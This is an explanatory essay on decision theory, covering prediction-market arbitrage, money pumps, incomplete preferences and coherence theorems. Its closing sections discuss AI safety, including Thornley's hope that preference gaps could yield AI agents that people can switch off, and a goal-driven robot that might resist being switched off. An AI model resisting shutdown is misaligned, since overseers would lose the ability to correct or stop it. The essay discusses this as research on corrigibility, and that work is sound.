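*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes a case in which stock prices added up no better than questionnaire answers, even though professional traders see prices side by side and make money from mismatches. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold outside investors about 5 per cent of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

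A 3Com share was therefore a package of 1.5 Palm shares and a claim on the rest of 3Com. Shareholders are not liable for a company's debts, so that claim could not be worth less than zero. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which made the Palm part worth about $143, but the whole package cost $81.81. The two prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a working business with plenty of cash, was worth about minus $60 a share.

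To profit from this, a trader would buy one 3Com share and sell 1.5 Palm shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and returning them later. The trader could return the Palm shares that 3Com had promised to hand out, and would be left with the rest of 3Com and some cash. But few Palm shares were available to the public, and borrowing them was expensive and often impossible, so many traders who thought Palm overpriced could not sell it. The price therefore depended on people willing to pay $95 for a share they could have obtained more cheaply by buying 3Com.

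Option prices support this explanation, because traders could use options to bet against Palm without borrowing its shares. Two weeks after the sale, these prices implied a value for Palm shares almost 30 per cent below their actual price. The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for about two months, and Lamont and Thaler found five similar cases from the same period. Many people could see the gap, but the cost of short selling used up most of the profit from closing it.

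### Two tickets on one question

Prediction markets trade tickets much like those on the football match. On Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on a blockchain, a YES ticket pays $1 if an event happens and a NO ticket pays $1 if it does not. Traders can bet against an event by buying NO, without having to borrow a ticket.

The exchange also makes the prices of the two tickets add up to $1 almost automatically. Anyone can deposit $1 to create a YES and a NO ticket, or return a pair for $1. An offer to buy YES at 40 cents also appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) checked this in a week of data with 308 million messages from the exchange. They found only 20 isolated mismatches, which they attribute to errors in the data feed.

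In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) recorded prices for 173 basketball games every few seconds. Across 3,042 markets, they found seven occasions during play when a trader could have made a sure profit from the two sides of one question, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Gebele and colleagues suspect that such rare cases may be data errors.

People don't need coherent beliefs to produce prices that add up. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO traded at about 96 cents. A trader who bought it would make roughly 4.2 per cent but have to lock money up for most of the year, so the price was compatible with near certainty that he would not return. Because a YES ticket and a NO ticket together can always be exchanged for $1, YES had to trade at about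 4 cents, even if nobody thought the chance was close to that. The two prices added up to $1, but neither was a good measure of what traders believed.

Gebele and Matthes model a ticket's price as its expected payoff multiplied by a discount that depends on the time until settlement. Near-certain tickets usually sell for less when settlement is further away, and the discount accounts for 48 to 88 per cent of that pattern.

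### When there are more than two outcomes

An election with several candidates is a harder test. Polymarket runs a separate market for each candidate. Exactly one YES ticket will pay $1, so the YES prices should sum to $1.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for inconsistent prices in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, and found them in 662 of 1,578 markets with several outcomes. They estimated that traders had made $39.6 million from inconsistent prices. About $29 million of this came from markets with several outcomes, and most of the rest came from pairs of YES and NO tickets. The most successful account made about $2 million.

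These figures are probably far too high as a measure of prices that failed to add up. Saguillo and colleagues worked from completed trades, not from the offers available at each moment. They carried a ticket's last price forward for up to two and a half hours when looking for gaps, and grouped an account's purchases over about an hour when calculating profits. Suppose a trader buys YES for 40 cents, some news arrives, and he then buys NO for 45 cents. He has locked in a profit of 15 cents because the price moved between his purchases, but the YES and NO prices may have summed to $1 throughout.

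Gebele and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months. They left out pairs of YES and NO tickets on one question, and counted only complete sets that a trader assembled within ten minutes, or sets bought within about ten seconds of being exchanged through the platform. Their total was $291,424, about 1% of the $29 million. Their method must miss some slower traders, but it is much closer to the arbitrage in the Dutch book argument.

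Average prices are also close to additive. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, reconstructed prices for 16,036 events with two to ten outcomes. They took the midpoint between the buying and selling price of each YES ticket. The midpoints, averaged over each market's life, summed to $1 whatever the number of outcomes. But at a fixed time before settlement, the sum tended to rise above $1 as the number of outcomes grew, most of all when settlement was 7 to 30 days away.

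A buyer of every YES ticket pays more than the midpoint for each one, so a complete set costs more when there are more outcomes. Zang and colleagues estimate that a set with ten outcomes costs about 10 cents more than a set with two. Almost all of this increase comes from the margins on the individual tickets, and about half of it appears even in sham events that they assembled from unrelated questions. These margins allow prices that do not add exactly, as the separate buying and selling prices did in the football example.

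### Cashing in before the result

Polymarket lets traders convert some sets of NO tickets into cash immediately, which allows an unusually clean comparison between price gaps that traders can close at once and gaps that they cannot. In an election with three candidates, if the YES tickets trade at 40 cents each, they sum to $1.20, and the NO tickets cost 60 cents each. Exactly two of the three NO tickets will pay $1, so a trader can buy all three for $1.80 and convert them into $2 immediately.

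If the YES tickets trade at 30 cents each, a trader can buy all three for 90 cents and be certain of $1. But the exchange does not convert a complete set of YES tickets, so the trader has to wait until after the election to collect.

The conversion also works for incomplete sets. NO tickets on candidates A and B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar plus a YES ticket on C pays the same, and the exchange will give a trader these in return for the two NO tickets. In general, it converts NO tickets on k outcomes into k − 1 dollars and YES tickets on all the other outcomes. It will not do the reverse conversion.

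Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the offers available during sampled hours in April and May 2026 and counted the episodes in which prices left a sure profit after fees. They found 36 where conversion was available and 2,098 where it was not. Of the 624 episodes whose durations they studied, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others closed much faster, with a median of 16 seconds for episodes without conversion and 8 seconds for episodes with it, although only five episodes with conversion had a known duration.

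An older version of Polymarket had no conversion, and gaps were about equally common on both sides. It also set prices by a formula and had less trading, so Gebele and colleagues do not claim to have shown that conversion caused the difference between the two periods. The contrast within 2026 is stronger evidence, because both kinds of gap arose in the same markets at the same time. Traders seem much more willing to correct prices when they can get their money back immediately.

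### Related events in separate markets

The same problem appears when related tickets trade in separate markets. A basketball team that wins by more than five points has also won the game, so a ticket on that margin should never cost more than a ticket on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 occasions when the margin ticket cost enough more to give a sure profit, 279 of them during play and mostly in the final minutes. These occasions lasted a median of 16 seconds and offered a median return of about 1 per cent. In about three-quarters of cases, only about 15 tickets could be traded at a time, so the profit would have been a matter of cents.

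Larger gaps persist between exchanges. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared tickets on the same events across several platforms. Even in the most heavily traded cases, prices were typically 2 to 4 per cent away from the point where buying YES on one platform and NO on the other would break even after trading costs. A trader who buys both tickets has to lock up money on both platforms until the event settles, because neither platform will cancel one ticket against the other.

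Traders also have to check that the tickets refer to the same event. Two platforms offered markets on the highest temperature in New York City, but one used the reading from Central Park and the other the reading from LaGuardia Airport. Both tickets could lose, so different prices would not have been a mistake.

The prices of combined bets match the prices of their parts less closely. A parlay pays only if several results all happen, so for unrelated games its price should be the product of the individual prices. If two results are priced at 50 cents each, the parlay should cost 25 cents. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that parlays on Kalshi, a large American exchange, cost more than this product, and that the excess grew with the number of games. There is less pressure to correct these prices because a trader copying a parlay would have to stake the winnings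 from one game on the next, which works only if the games come one after another and the later price does not move.

### What makes prices add

People price packages more consistently when they can compare the parts with the whole, as List's bidders did when they saw both sets of cards. In a market, one trader who notices a mismatch can correct it for everyone, but only if the trade is worthwhile. The trader must be able to sell the overpriced part short at low cost, which was the obstacle with Palm, pay less in fees and margins than the gap is worth, and get the money back soon. Prices can therefore sum to $1 even when several thousand traders have incoherent probabilities, if a few others can exchange a complete set of tickets for a dollar.

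## Preference cycles, gaps in preference and the money pump

Unlike a Dutch book, which exploits prices and whose tickets can all be traded at once, a money pump exploits preferences through a sequence of trades. The result therefore also depends on what the agent expects to happen next and what she remembers.

### Three posts and a $20 fee

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson retells the 1955 story of the job candidate with a dean who takes bribes. The candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000, which we can call A. The other posts are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs him only $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot to give up. The dean then sells him three swaps:

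1. He pays $20 and swaps A for C.
2. He pays $20 and swaps C for B.
3. He pays $20 and swaps B for A.

He now has the post he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

Cycles like this can come from ordinary tastes. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, but can taste the difference that two make. When he tastes no difference, he prefers less sugar, so he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three lumps to one.

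If the drinker cared only about taste, he would be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but would still prefer three to one. That breaks transitivity without a cycle of preferences. A trader can still exploit him, because a tiny gift is enough to make an indifferent agent trade, as Stuart Armstrong notes in *Money pumping* (2009). The trader pays him a cent to go from three lumps to two and another cent to go from two to one, then charges him more than two cents to go back to three.

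The candidate loses his $60 only if three conditions hold. The dean must know his preferences and control all three posts. The candidate must accept every swap for a post he prefers to his current one, without considering what the dean will offer next. And when the dean offers him A at the end, he must not care that he gave it up two swaps earlier.

The fee must also be small enough that he will pay it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some tiny amount to get it. The blog post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* questions this. If a cent is too much, the dean could charge a small chance of losing a cent, but nobody can physically arrange arbitrarily small chances. So a candidate might prefer each post to the next by less than any fee the dean could charge. He would go round the cycle for ever, and the dean would earn nothing. This exception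 matters little in practice, because such a candidate is almost indistinguishable from one who is indifferent between the posts.

### Four ways to handle a series of choices

So far the candidate has been myopic, meaning that he judges each swap as if it were the last choice he would make. A naive chooser looks at all his available plans and starts on one he likes, but ignores how he will choose later. A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and plans around them. A resolute chooser picks a plan and keeps to it, even if he comes to prefer something else on the way.

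A naive candidate has four possible results: A for nothing, C for $20, B for $40 and A for $60. He can't pick the best, because for each result there is another he prefers. Gustafsson therefore gives him a weaker rule, which is to discard a result if another one beats it and also beats everything it beats. This removes only A for $60, so he may reasonably set out to get B. But once he has B, he can no longer get A for nothing. He prefers A to B even at another $20, so he pays and ends up with A for $60, the result he had discarded.

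Gustafsson thinks this pump is unconvincing unless the candidate knows all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. A sophisticated candidate with that knowledge can escape by reasoning backwards from the last swap. If he held B, he would pay to get A, so accepting B at the second swap would mean ending up with A after paying $60 in total. He would rather stay with C. The first swap therefore gets him C for $20, which he prefers to keeping A, so he accepts it and then stops.

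A resolute candidate can also escape the money pump. If he plans to get B, he stops once he has it, even though by then he would rather pay for A, much as a dieter might turn down a cake she wants.

### Pumps against people who look ahead

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a pump that works against sophisticated choosers. The dean makes three offers, repeats any offer that the candidate refuses, and charges a fee only for the last swap, from B to A. The candidate again reasons backwards. He will accept the last offer, whatever it is. Suppose he has already taken C. If he accepts B next, he will then pay for A. If he refuses B, the dean will offer it again and he will end up with it. He prefers A with the fee to B, so he will accept B when it is first offered. If he refuses C at the start, he will also end up with B. He therefore accepts all three swaps and pays for the post he already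 had.

This reasoning assumes that, after a mistake, the candidate would still choose sensibly and trust himself to do so. If he expected one mistake to lead to others, his best first move could change. Gustafsson prefers a pump that does not need this assumption. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep A for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B for nothing, and if he refuses that too, C for nothing. The offers stop once he accepts one.

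At the last offer, he would swap A for C. At the second, he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first, he is choosing between A for $20 and B, and he pays the dean the $20 to avoid ending up with B. He could have kept A by refusing every offer, but he knows that he would not refuse them all.

If the preferences remain cyclic when every option becomes slightly better or worse by the same amount, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers until the candidate pays more than $1,000,000. But the candidate would have to reason backward through a very long chain of offers to see why he should pay, so only an extremely far-sighted agent risks the largest losses.

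The pump with a payment up front does not work on a myopic candidate at all. He refuses to pay $20 for what he already has, refuses B because he prefers A, and then takes C for nothing. The results for all four choosers are as follows:

| Chooser | Three swaps in a row | Repeated offers | Payment up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Pays for A | Pays for A | Gets C for nothing |
| Naive | May pay for A | May pay for A | Gets B or C for nothing |
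| Sophisticated | Buys C and stops | Pays for A | Pays for A |
| Resolute | Does not pay for A | Does not pay for A | Does not pay for A |

A dean who wants to make money therefore has to know both what the candidate prefers and how he plans. Repeated offers work on the widest range of people, but only if the candidate trusts his own judgment after making a mistake.

The candidate might adopt a stricter rule and refuse any step that could lead to a result he would never choose from all the results available. He would then refuse to pay up front. Gustafsson replies with a pump that begins with a lottery giving the candidate an equal chance of each post. After the draw, the dean will offer to swap the post he has won for the one he prefers to it, for $40, and he will accept. These swaps only shuffle the three posts, so before the draw his prospect is the original lottery minus $40. The dean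 then offers to cancel the later swap for $20, and the candidate pays. His rule does not help, because the results he can realistically expect are the lottery minus $20 or minus $40, and he would never choose either if he could have the original lottery for nothing.

Resolute choosers escape these pumps because they reject an assumption Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which holds that only the options still open should matter to a choice. Under this assumption, a candidate who holds B and prefers A at the asking price should buy A, whatever he planned. The assumption is debatable as a rule of rationality, and it often fails to describe people because they do keep to plans. A cycle in someone's preferences is therefore not enough to predict that he will lose money.

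### Pumps that work only once

The dean can run his original pump again immediately, because he and the candidate are back where they started. Armstrong calls this a strong money pump. A weak money pump leaves the agent with what she would have had without trading, minus the fees, but a lottery has taken place, so the trader has to wait for another one before he can repeat the pump.

Suppose a woman prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Her preferences violate independence, because the last two options are one-in-four chances of the 80 per cent gamble and the certain $3,000, respectively.

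She has a ticket for a draw that gives her a one-in-four chance of $3,000. For $1, a trader offers to replace the prize with an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. That gives her a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall, so she accepts. If she loses the draw, she is $1 worse off than if she had kept her ticket. If she wins, she now prefers the certain $3,000 and pays another dollar to change the prize back, which leaves her $2 worse off.

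Armstrong proves that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if the preferences are transitive. If the preferences are transitive, the agent is immune to weak pumps if and only if they also satisfy independence. He adds that an agent can compensate by looking ahead. If the woman sees that she would change the prize back, she will refuse the first swap and behave as if her preferences satisfied independence, although they still violate it.

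An agent is also less likely to notice the problem when the pump is weak. A candidate who pays $60 twice for his own job will almost certainly notice, but a woman who loses a dollar around a draw worth thousands may never do so.

### Two careers that she cannot rank

The money pumps so far assume completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose a woman has offers of a teaching post in her home town (A) and a research post abroad (B), and after long thought she cannot rank them. If she were indifferent, adding $500 to either salary would make her prefer that post. If it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences.

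Completeness requires only that an agent would rank any two options, or find them equally good, if she compared them. Gustafsson likens such an agent to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having stored the answer. A person who has never thought about two careers can therefore satisfy completeness. The woman with two offers doesn't, because she has compared them and still can't rank them or find them equally good.

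One choice can't reveal such a gap, because she has to pick something. An observer could look for it by offering slightly better versions of each post and seeing whether her choice becomes predictable. Economists also look for gaps in data on whole populations. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Beresteanu and Rigotti give each option an upper and a lower utility, so some pairs of options may be impossible to compare. They show that an instrumental variable, an outside factor used to separate causes, can let economists reject the hypothesis that every consumer has complete preferences. They apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

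Let A-minus be the teaching post with a salary $500 lower. The woman prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. She holds A, and someone offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A-minus for B, and she may accept that too, which leaves her with the post she started with at $500 less.

But she did not have to accept either swap, whereas the candidate preferred every swap he made. If she tosses a coin each time, she has a one-in-four chance of ending up with A-minus. The trader also takes a risk, because she may stop after the first swap and leave him with the teaching post instead of the research post.

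Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap, because accepting it might lead to something worse than A and can't lead to anything she prefers to A. That piece of caution blocks this pump, but he uses it to build another, with four offers:

1. She keeps A but gives up $500 of salary.
2. She keeps A but gives up $1,000.
3. She swaps A for B.
4. She swaps A for B with a salary $500 lower.

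Accepting any of them ends the series, and if she refuses them all she keeps A at full salary. At the fourth offer she might choose either way. Refusing the third could leave her with the worse version of B and could not get her anything she prefers to B, so she would accept B. At the second offer she would then be choosing between A at $1,000 less and B, which she can't rank, so she might accept the $1,000 cut. Refusing the first offer risks that larger loss and, again, would not get her anything she prefers, so if she is cautious she accepts the $500 cut.

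### Remembering what she turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed never settling for an option worse than one you have already turned down, a policy that blocks both pumps. He restates it in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a blog post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Under this policy, a woman who has given up A for B will refuse A-minus. In the series of four offers, if she refuses to lose $500, she will not later agree to lose $1,000, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

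The policy does not require her to act against her preferences if she knows which offers are coming and her preferences are transitive. Suppose it ruled out an option that she preferred to everything else still available. It would do so only because she had turned down a better option, A. By transitivity, everything else available would also be worse than A, so she would never have given A up if she had looked ahead.

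The job candidate can follow the policy only by acting against his preferences. When he holds B and the dean offers him A for a fee, the policy requires him to refuse, because he has already turned down A without a fee. But he prefers A to B even with the fee. An agent with a cycle therefore needs willpower, or something like it, in addition to the memory that is enough to protect an agent with a gap.

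Gustafsson would object that the policy breaks decision-tree separability. Once the woman has given up A, he sees no reason why it should affect her choice between B and A-minus. That may be a reason not to call her fully rational, but she can still remember A. The policy also affects only choices that her preferences leave open, so she never has to choose against her preferences to follow it.

If she forgets her earlier choices, she can drift from A to B to A-minus without noticing the loss. The same could happen to an organisation whose staff change between decisions.

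Another way to avoid the loss is to trade only for something she prefers to what she has. Wentworth suggested this earlier, in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Thornley points out that this rule can make her miss a gain. If someone offers her B for A, and then a better-paid version of A for B, she refuses the first swap and so never gets the rise. Thornley's fuller rule covers this case too. Under it, the chooser treats her preferences as a set of utility functions, one for each way of weighing the posts, and avoids any series of trades if another available series does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

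The simple policy works badly when offers come as a surprise. A commenter on the blog post *Let’s look for coherence theorems* imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor and finds all the later ones worse. If she follows the policy strictly, she will stay single even if she would rather marry one of them.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more careful rule. At each choice, the agent first sets aside every plan that its current preferences rule out. It may then pick any remaining plan that it did not earlier consider worse than another plan available at the time. If the woman prefers marrying the third suitor to staying single, she rules out staying single at the first step, so remembering the first suitor does not lead her to stay single.

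Petersen requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. If there is no uncertainty, such an agent can't be forced into a sure loss, even if it is myopic. If it follows his rule, it also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain by accident. He proves this for sophisticated choosers with or without uncertainty. For naive choosers facing uncertainty, he also has to assume that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He shows that a sophisticated chooser who uses a similar rule, but without the memory his rule includes, can still miss a gain or accept a loss.

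### Whether any theorem covers every agent

An agent with gaps in its preferences can't be an expected utility maximiser, because a single set of utilities makes one option in every pair better or makes the two equal. If such an agent can still avoid losses, then avoiding losses does not require maximising expected utility. Thornley claims more generally that no theorem shows that all agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in at least one case and never does worse.

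The theorems people usually cite do not fill this gap. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the four axioms to utilities but not to losses. The Dutch book theorem concerns losses, but it applies to betting prices and does not restrict preferences between outcomes. The complete class theorem in statistics comes closer. It shows roughly that, under certain conditions, any undominated way of choosing maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes the agent already has a complete ranking of outcomes. Money-pump arguments link the axioms to losses, but they need further assumptions, such as decision-tree separability.

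*Let's look for coherence theorems* supports Thornley with a counterexample that does not depend on gaps in preference. A player can pass and get 0, or pick any whole number. She gets −1 if her number matches a hidden one, and 1 otherwise. Passing is not dominated, because every number she could pick loses in one case. But no expected utility maximiser would pass. Let g be the utility she gains by moving from 0 to 1, and l the utility she loses by moving from 0 to −1. If a number has probability p of being the hidden one, picking it changes her expected utility by (1 − p)g − pl, which is positive whenever p is less than g/(g + l). There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities sum to 1, so some number always has a small enough probability.

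The example is sound, but it also shows that avoiding dominated strategies is a weak requirement. As a commenter on the post complains, a player who refuses excellent bets merely because she could lose seems to be doing something wrong. The post's author thinks the general claim holds for games with a single move, but doesn't know whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

Several critics replied to Thornley that the theorems still constrain agents, and that few people had claimed more. They have a point, because an agent with additive prices can't be Dutch booked at those prices, and an agent with cyclic preferences avoids money pumps only by overriding some of those preferences or by not meeting a trader who would exploit them. But Thornley is right that these results don't together show that an agent that avoids losses must maximise expected utility.

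### Whether the gaps would last

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no shared preference between anchovy and either of the others. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they may be stuck with mushroom, even though those two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

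Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a randomized contract. With a certain probability John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and with another probability David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

Suppose the contract moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. John's expected utility falls by 0.1 on the first change and rises by 0.2 on the second, while David's rises by 0.2 on the first and falls by 0.1 on the second, so each gains 0.1 overall. Wentworth and Lorell infer that a single agent with gaps of this kind in its preferences would likewise commit itself to more complete preferences, until it maximised utility. This reverses Wentworth's view in *Why Subagents?* that a system with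 incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy.

The paper lists several weaknesses in its own argument. John and David think about future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they trade. They must also agree about which offers are likely, and the contract may need to change as they learn more.

Thornley replies that the pair don't need a contract if they can see that accepting anchovy will lead to pepperoni, because his rule already requires them to accept it. He adds that if they can't see ahead, they will never know they missed the pepperoni, so missing it gives them no reason to change.

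Wentworth answers that people often look ahead without knowing exactly what they will be offered. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they may think a later offer of pepperoni is likely but not certain. He also doubts that small decision trees, which lay out every offer in advance, model most real situations well. I think this is the strongest part of his case, because few real agents receive a full list of future offers.

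But the contract helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Thornley imagines two equally likely futures. In one, an agent that picks A misses a better version of A, and in the other, an agent that picks B misses a better version of B. If the agent picks A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing to A or to B would not reduce it.

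An agent might also fill the gaps in its preferences by following Thornley's rule. Each time it turns something down, it has a new reason to refuse anything worse, so its later choices look more and more like those of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this can happen, but thinks it might take a very long time or never finish. He also accepts that such an agent would not object to completing its preferences at once. This worries him because he hopes to use preference gaps to design AI agents that people can switch off.

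Petersen tries to limit how far this process can go. He proves that if no new options appear, the agent's choice between the options it found acceptable at the start remains arbitrary. For the case where new options do appear, he divides the options into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but cannot compare options from different classes. The number of options the agent might still pick arbitrarily is then never smaller than the number of classes.

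This limit depends on the strong assumption that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. The woman with two job offers would probably violate it. She can compare the teaching post at full salary with the same post unpaid, and would surely prefer the research post to unpaid teaching. By Petersen's assumption she could then compare the two posts at full salary, but she can't. His proof therefore doesn't apply to people whose gaps in preference close when the difference in money is large enough, and most human gaps are probably like that.

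Wentworth has a different objection to Petersen. Petersen argues that an agent doesn't complete its preferences by settling on one of several acceptable plans, because it could have settled on another. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will stop, but it chose the water arbitrarily. Wentworth replies that he cares about what the agent does after it has chosen, when it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Both are partly right about predicting behaviour. An observer who arrives after the mule has set off can treat it as preferring water, but would be unwise to assume it will choose water again tomorrow.

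### Predicting plans instead of single choices

We should expect agents who avoid sure losses, and who know which offers are coming, to avoid plans that leave them paying for something they could have kept. But we can't predict much about how they will answer when asked to compare two options at a time. The job candidate could tell a researcher that he prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and still follow a plan that loses him no money to the dean.

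An expected utility maximiser would avoid the loss, but so would a resolute person with cyclic preferences, a person with gaps in her preferences who remembers what she has turned down, or someone who refuses every trade. An observer could change the offers to tell them apart. Raising one salary by $500 should settle the choice for someone who was indifferent between two posts, but perhaps not for someone who couldn't rank them. If the dean released the candidate from any commitment to his plan halfway through and made him a new offer, his cyclic preferences might show in his choices again.

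## When two options count as the same

The job candidate's choices form a cycle only if the professorship he buys back from the dean counts as the same option as the one he gave up. So anyone who reports a cycle has already decided which differences between options don't matter.

### Apples, tea and mountains

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values. In one of his examples, a dinner guest sees a single apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. These choices break a standard rule that someone who picks an option from a larger set should also pick it from a smaller set that still contains it. But she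 isn't confused, because she sees taking the last apple as a different act from taking one of two.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Mamou also credits Sen with a variant of the example that produces a full cycle. A host offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever one she leaves. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the two apples, though, she politely takes the small one.

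Information can have the same effect as manners. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses Sen's example of a man who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He turns down the tea because he has learned something about the house he would visit.

Bossert and Suzumura deal with the last apple by listing, for each set of options, the ones that a social norm forbids. They then test whether the person chose the best remaining option. The guest passes because, when there was only one apple, taking nothing was her only permitted option. But they place almost no limit on what the list may contain. An observer could forbid whatever the person did not choose every time, and any choices would pass. The observer therefore needs some evidence for the norm besides the choices it is meant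 to explain.

The philosopher John Broome (1993) raises the problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* with a traveller called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. Choosing Rome over mountaineering seems cultured to him rather than cowardly.

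The cycle disappears if we count "staying at home" as two options. Maurice then ranks staying at home after turning down Rome first, Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering last.

Suppose someone runs a money pump on Maurice, charging him to swap home for mountaineering, mountaineering for Rome, and Rome for home. He ends up back at home, having lost the fees. He has paid for nothing if home is a single option, but if it counts as two, he may have got what he paid for, an evening at home without feeling like a coward.

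### Splitting options only for a good reason

We can remove any cycle of preferences by splitting one option into two. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, imagines an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. We can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. If we may always split options this way, the rule against cycles excludes nothing.

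Broome's remedy is to count two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home really would be cowardly, Maurice has a justifier and may count it as two options. Herb cares only about returns, and the return on Fiat does not depend on which other shares he could have bought, so he presumably has no justifier.

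Like Gustafsson's rule for money pumps, Broome's rule makes a test of consistency depend on a judgment about reasons. Broome welcomes that result because he is arguing against followers of David Hume who hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. He thinks they must either accept that some single preferences are irrational or allow every pattern of choice.

It is often hard to judge whether two options count as the same. In Filipović's variation, Maurice knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly justifies splitting the option in two, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't. If it doesn't, we need to explain why cowardice does. Filipović concludes that we should stop splitting options and accept that rules such as transitivity apply only in some domains.

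Choices alone can't settle which option to split, either. Mamou describes a second traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed at home, so in her case the option to split is Rome.

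Mamou reports a proposal by the philosopher James Dreier for finding out whether Maurice really sees two ways of staying at home. Dreier would ask him to compare mountaineering with turning down Rome to stay at home. If Maurice prefers staying at home in that comparison, he does see two ways. But he can only imagine this choice, because if mountaineering is on offer and he stays at home, he has turned down the mountains. His answer may be sincere, but nobody can check it by watching what he does.

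Someone who only wants to describe behaviour can instead ask whether the person acts on a reason elsewhere, regardless of whether it is a good one. If Maurice dislikes feeling like a coward, we would expect him to choose white-water rafting over an evening at home too. This is a new prediction, and it could turn out to be false. But if we split Fiat into two options, we predict nothing beyond the choices we were trying to explain.

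### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes splitting as far as it can go. He was responding to the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. The outcomes in a utility function need not be desserts or holidays. Each outcome can be a whole history of the world, including everything the agent does in it. Shah's argument then goes as follows:

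1. The coherence theorems allow an agent to have preferences over whole histories.
2. For any behaviour, some utility function gives 1 to every history in which the agent behaves in that way and 0 to every other history.
3. The behaviour maximises this function, so coherence alone rules out no behaviour.
4. Some behaviour is not directed at any goal.
5. An agent can therefore be coherent without pursuing a goal.

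Shah's example for the fourth step is a robot that just twitches. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might try to stop people from switching it off, but this one doesn't have that goal. The twitching robot still gets the highest possible score from the function that gives 1 to the twitches it actually makes.

The second step also works if the agent faces chance events. The function gives 1 to every history in which the agent responds to events in its usual way, whatever those events turn out to be, so its behaviour is certain to score 1. Losing money to a money pump doesn't count against the agent unless it ranks histories by how much money it has left.

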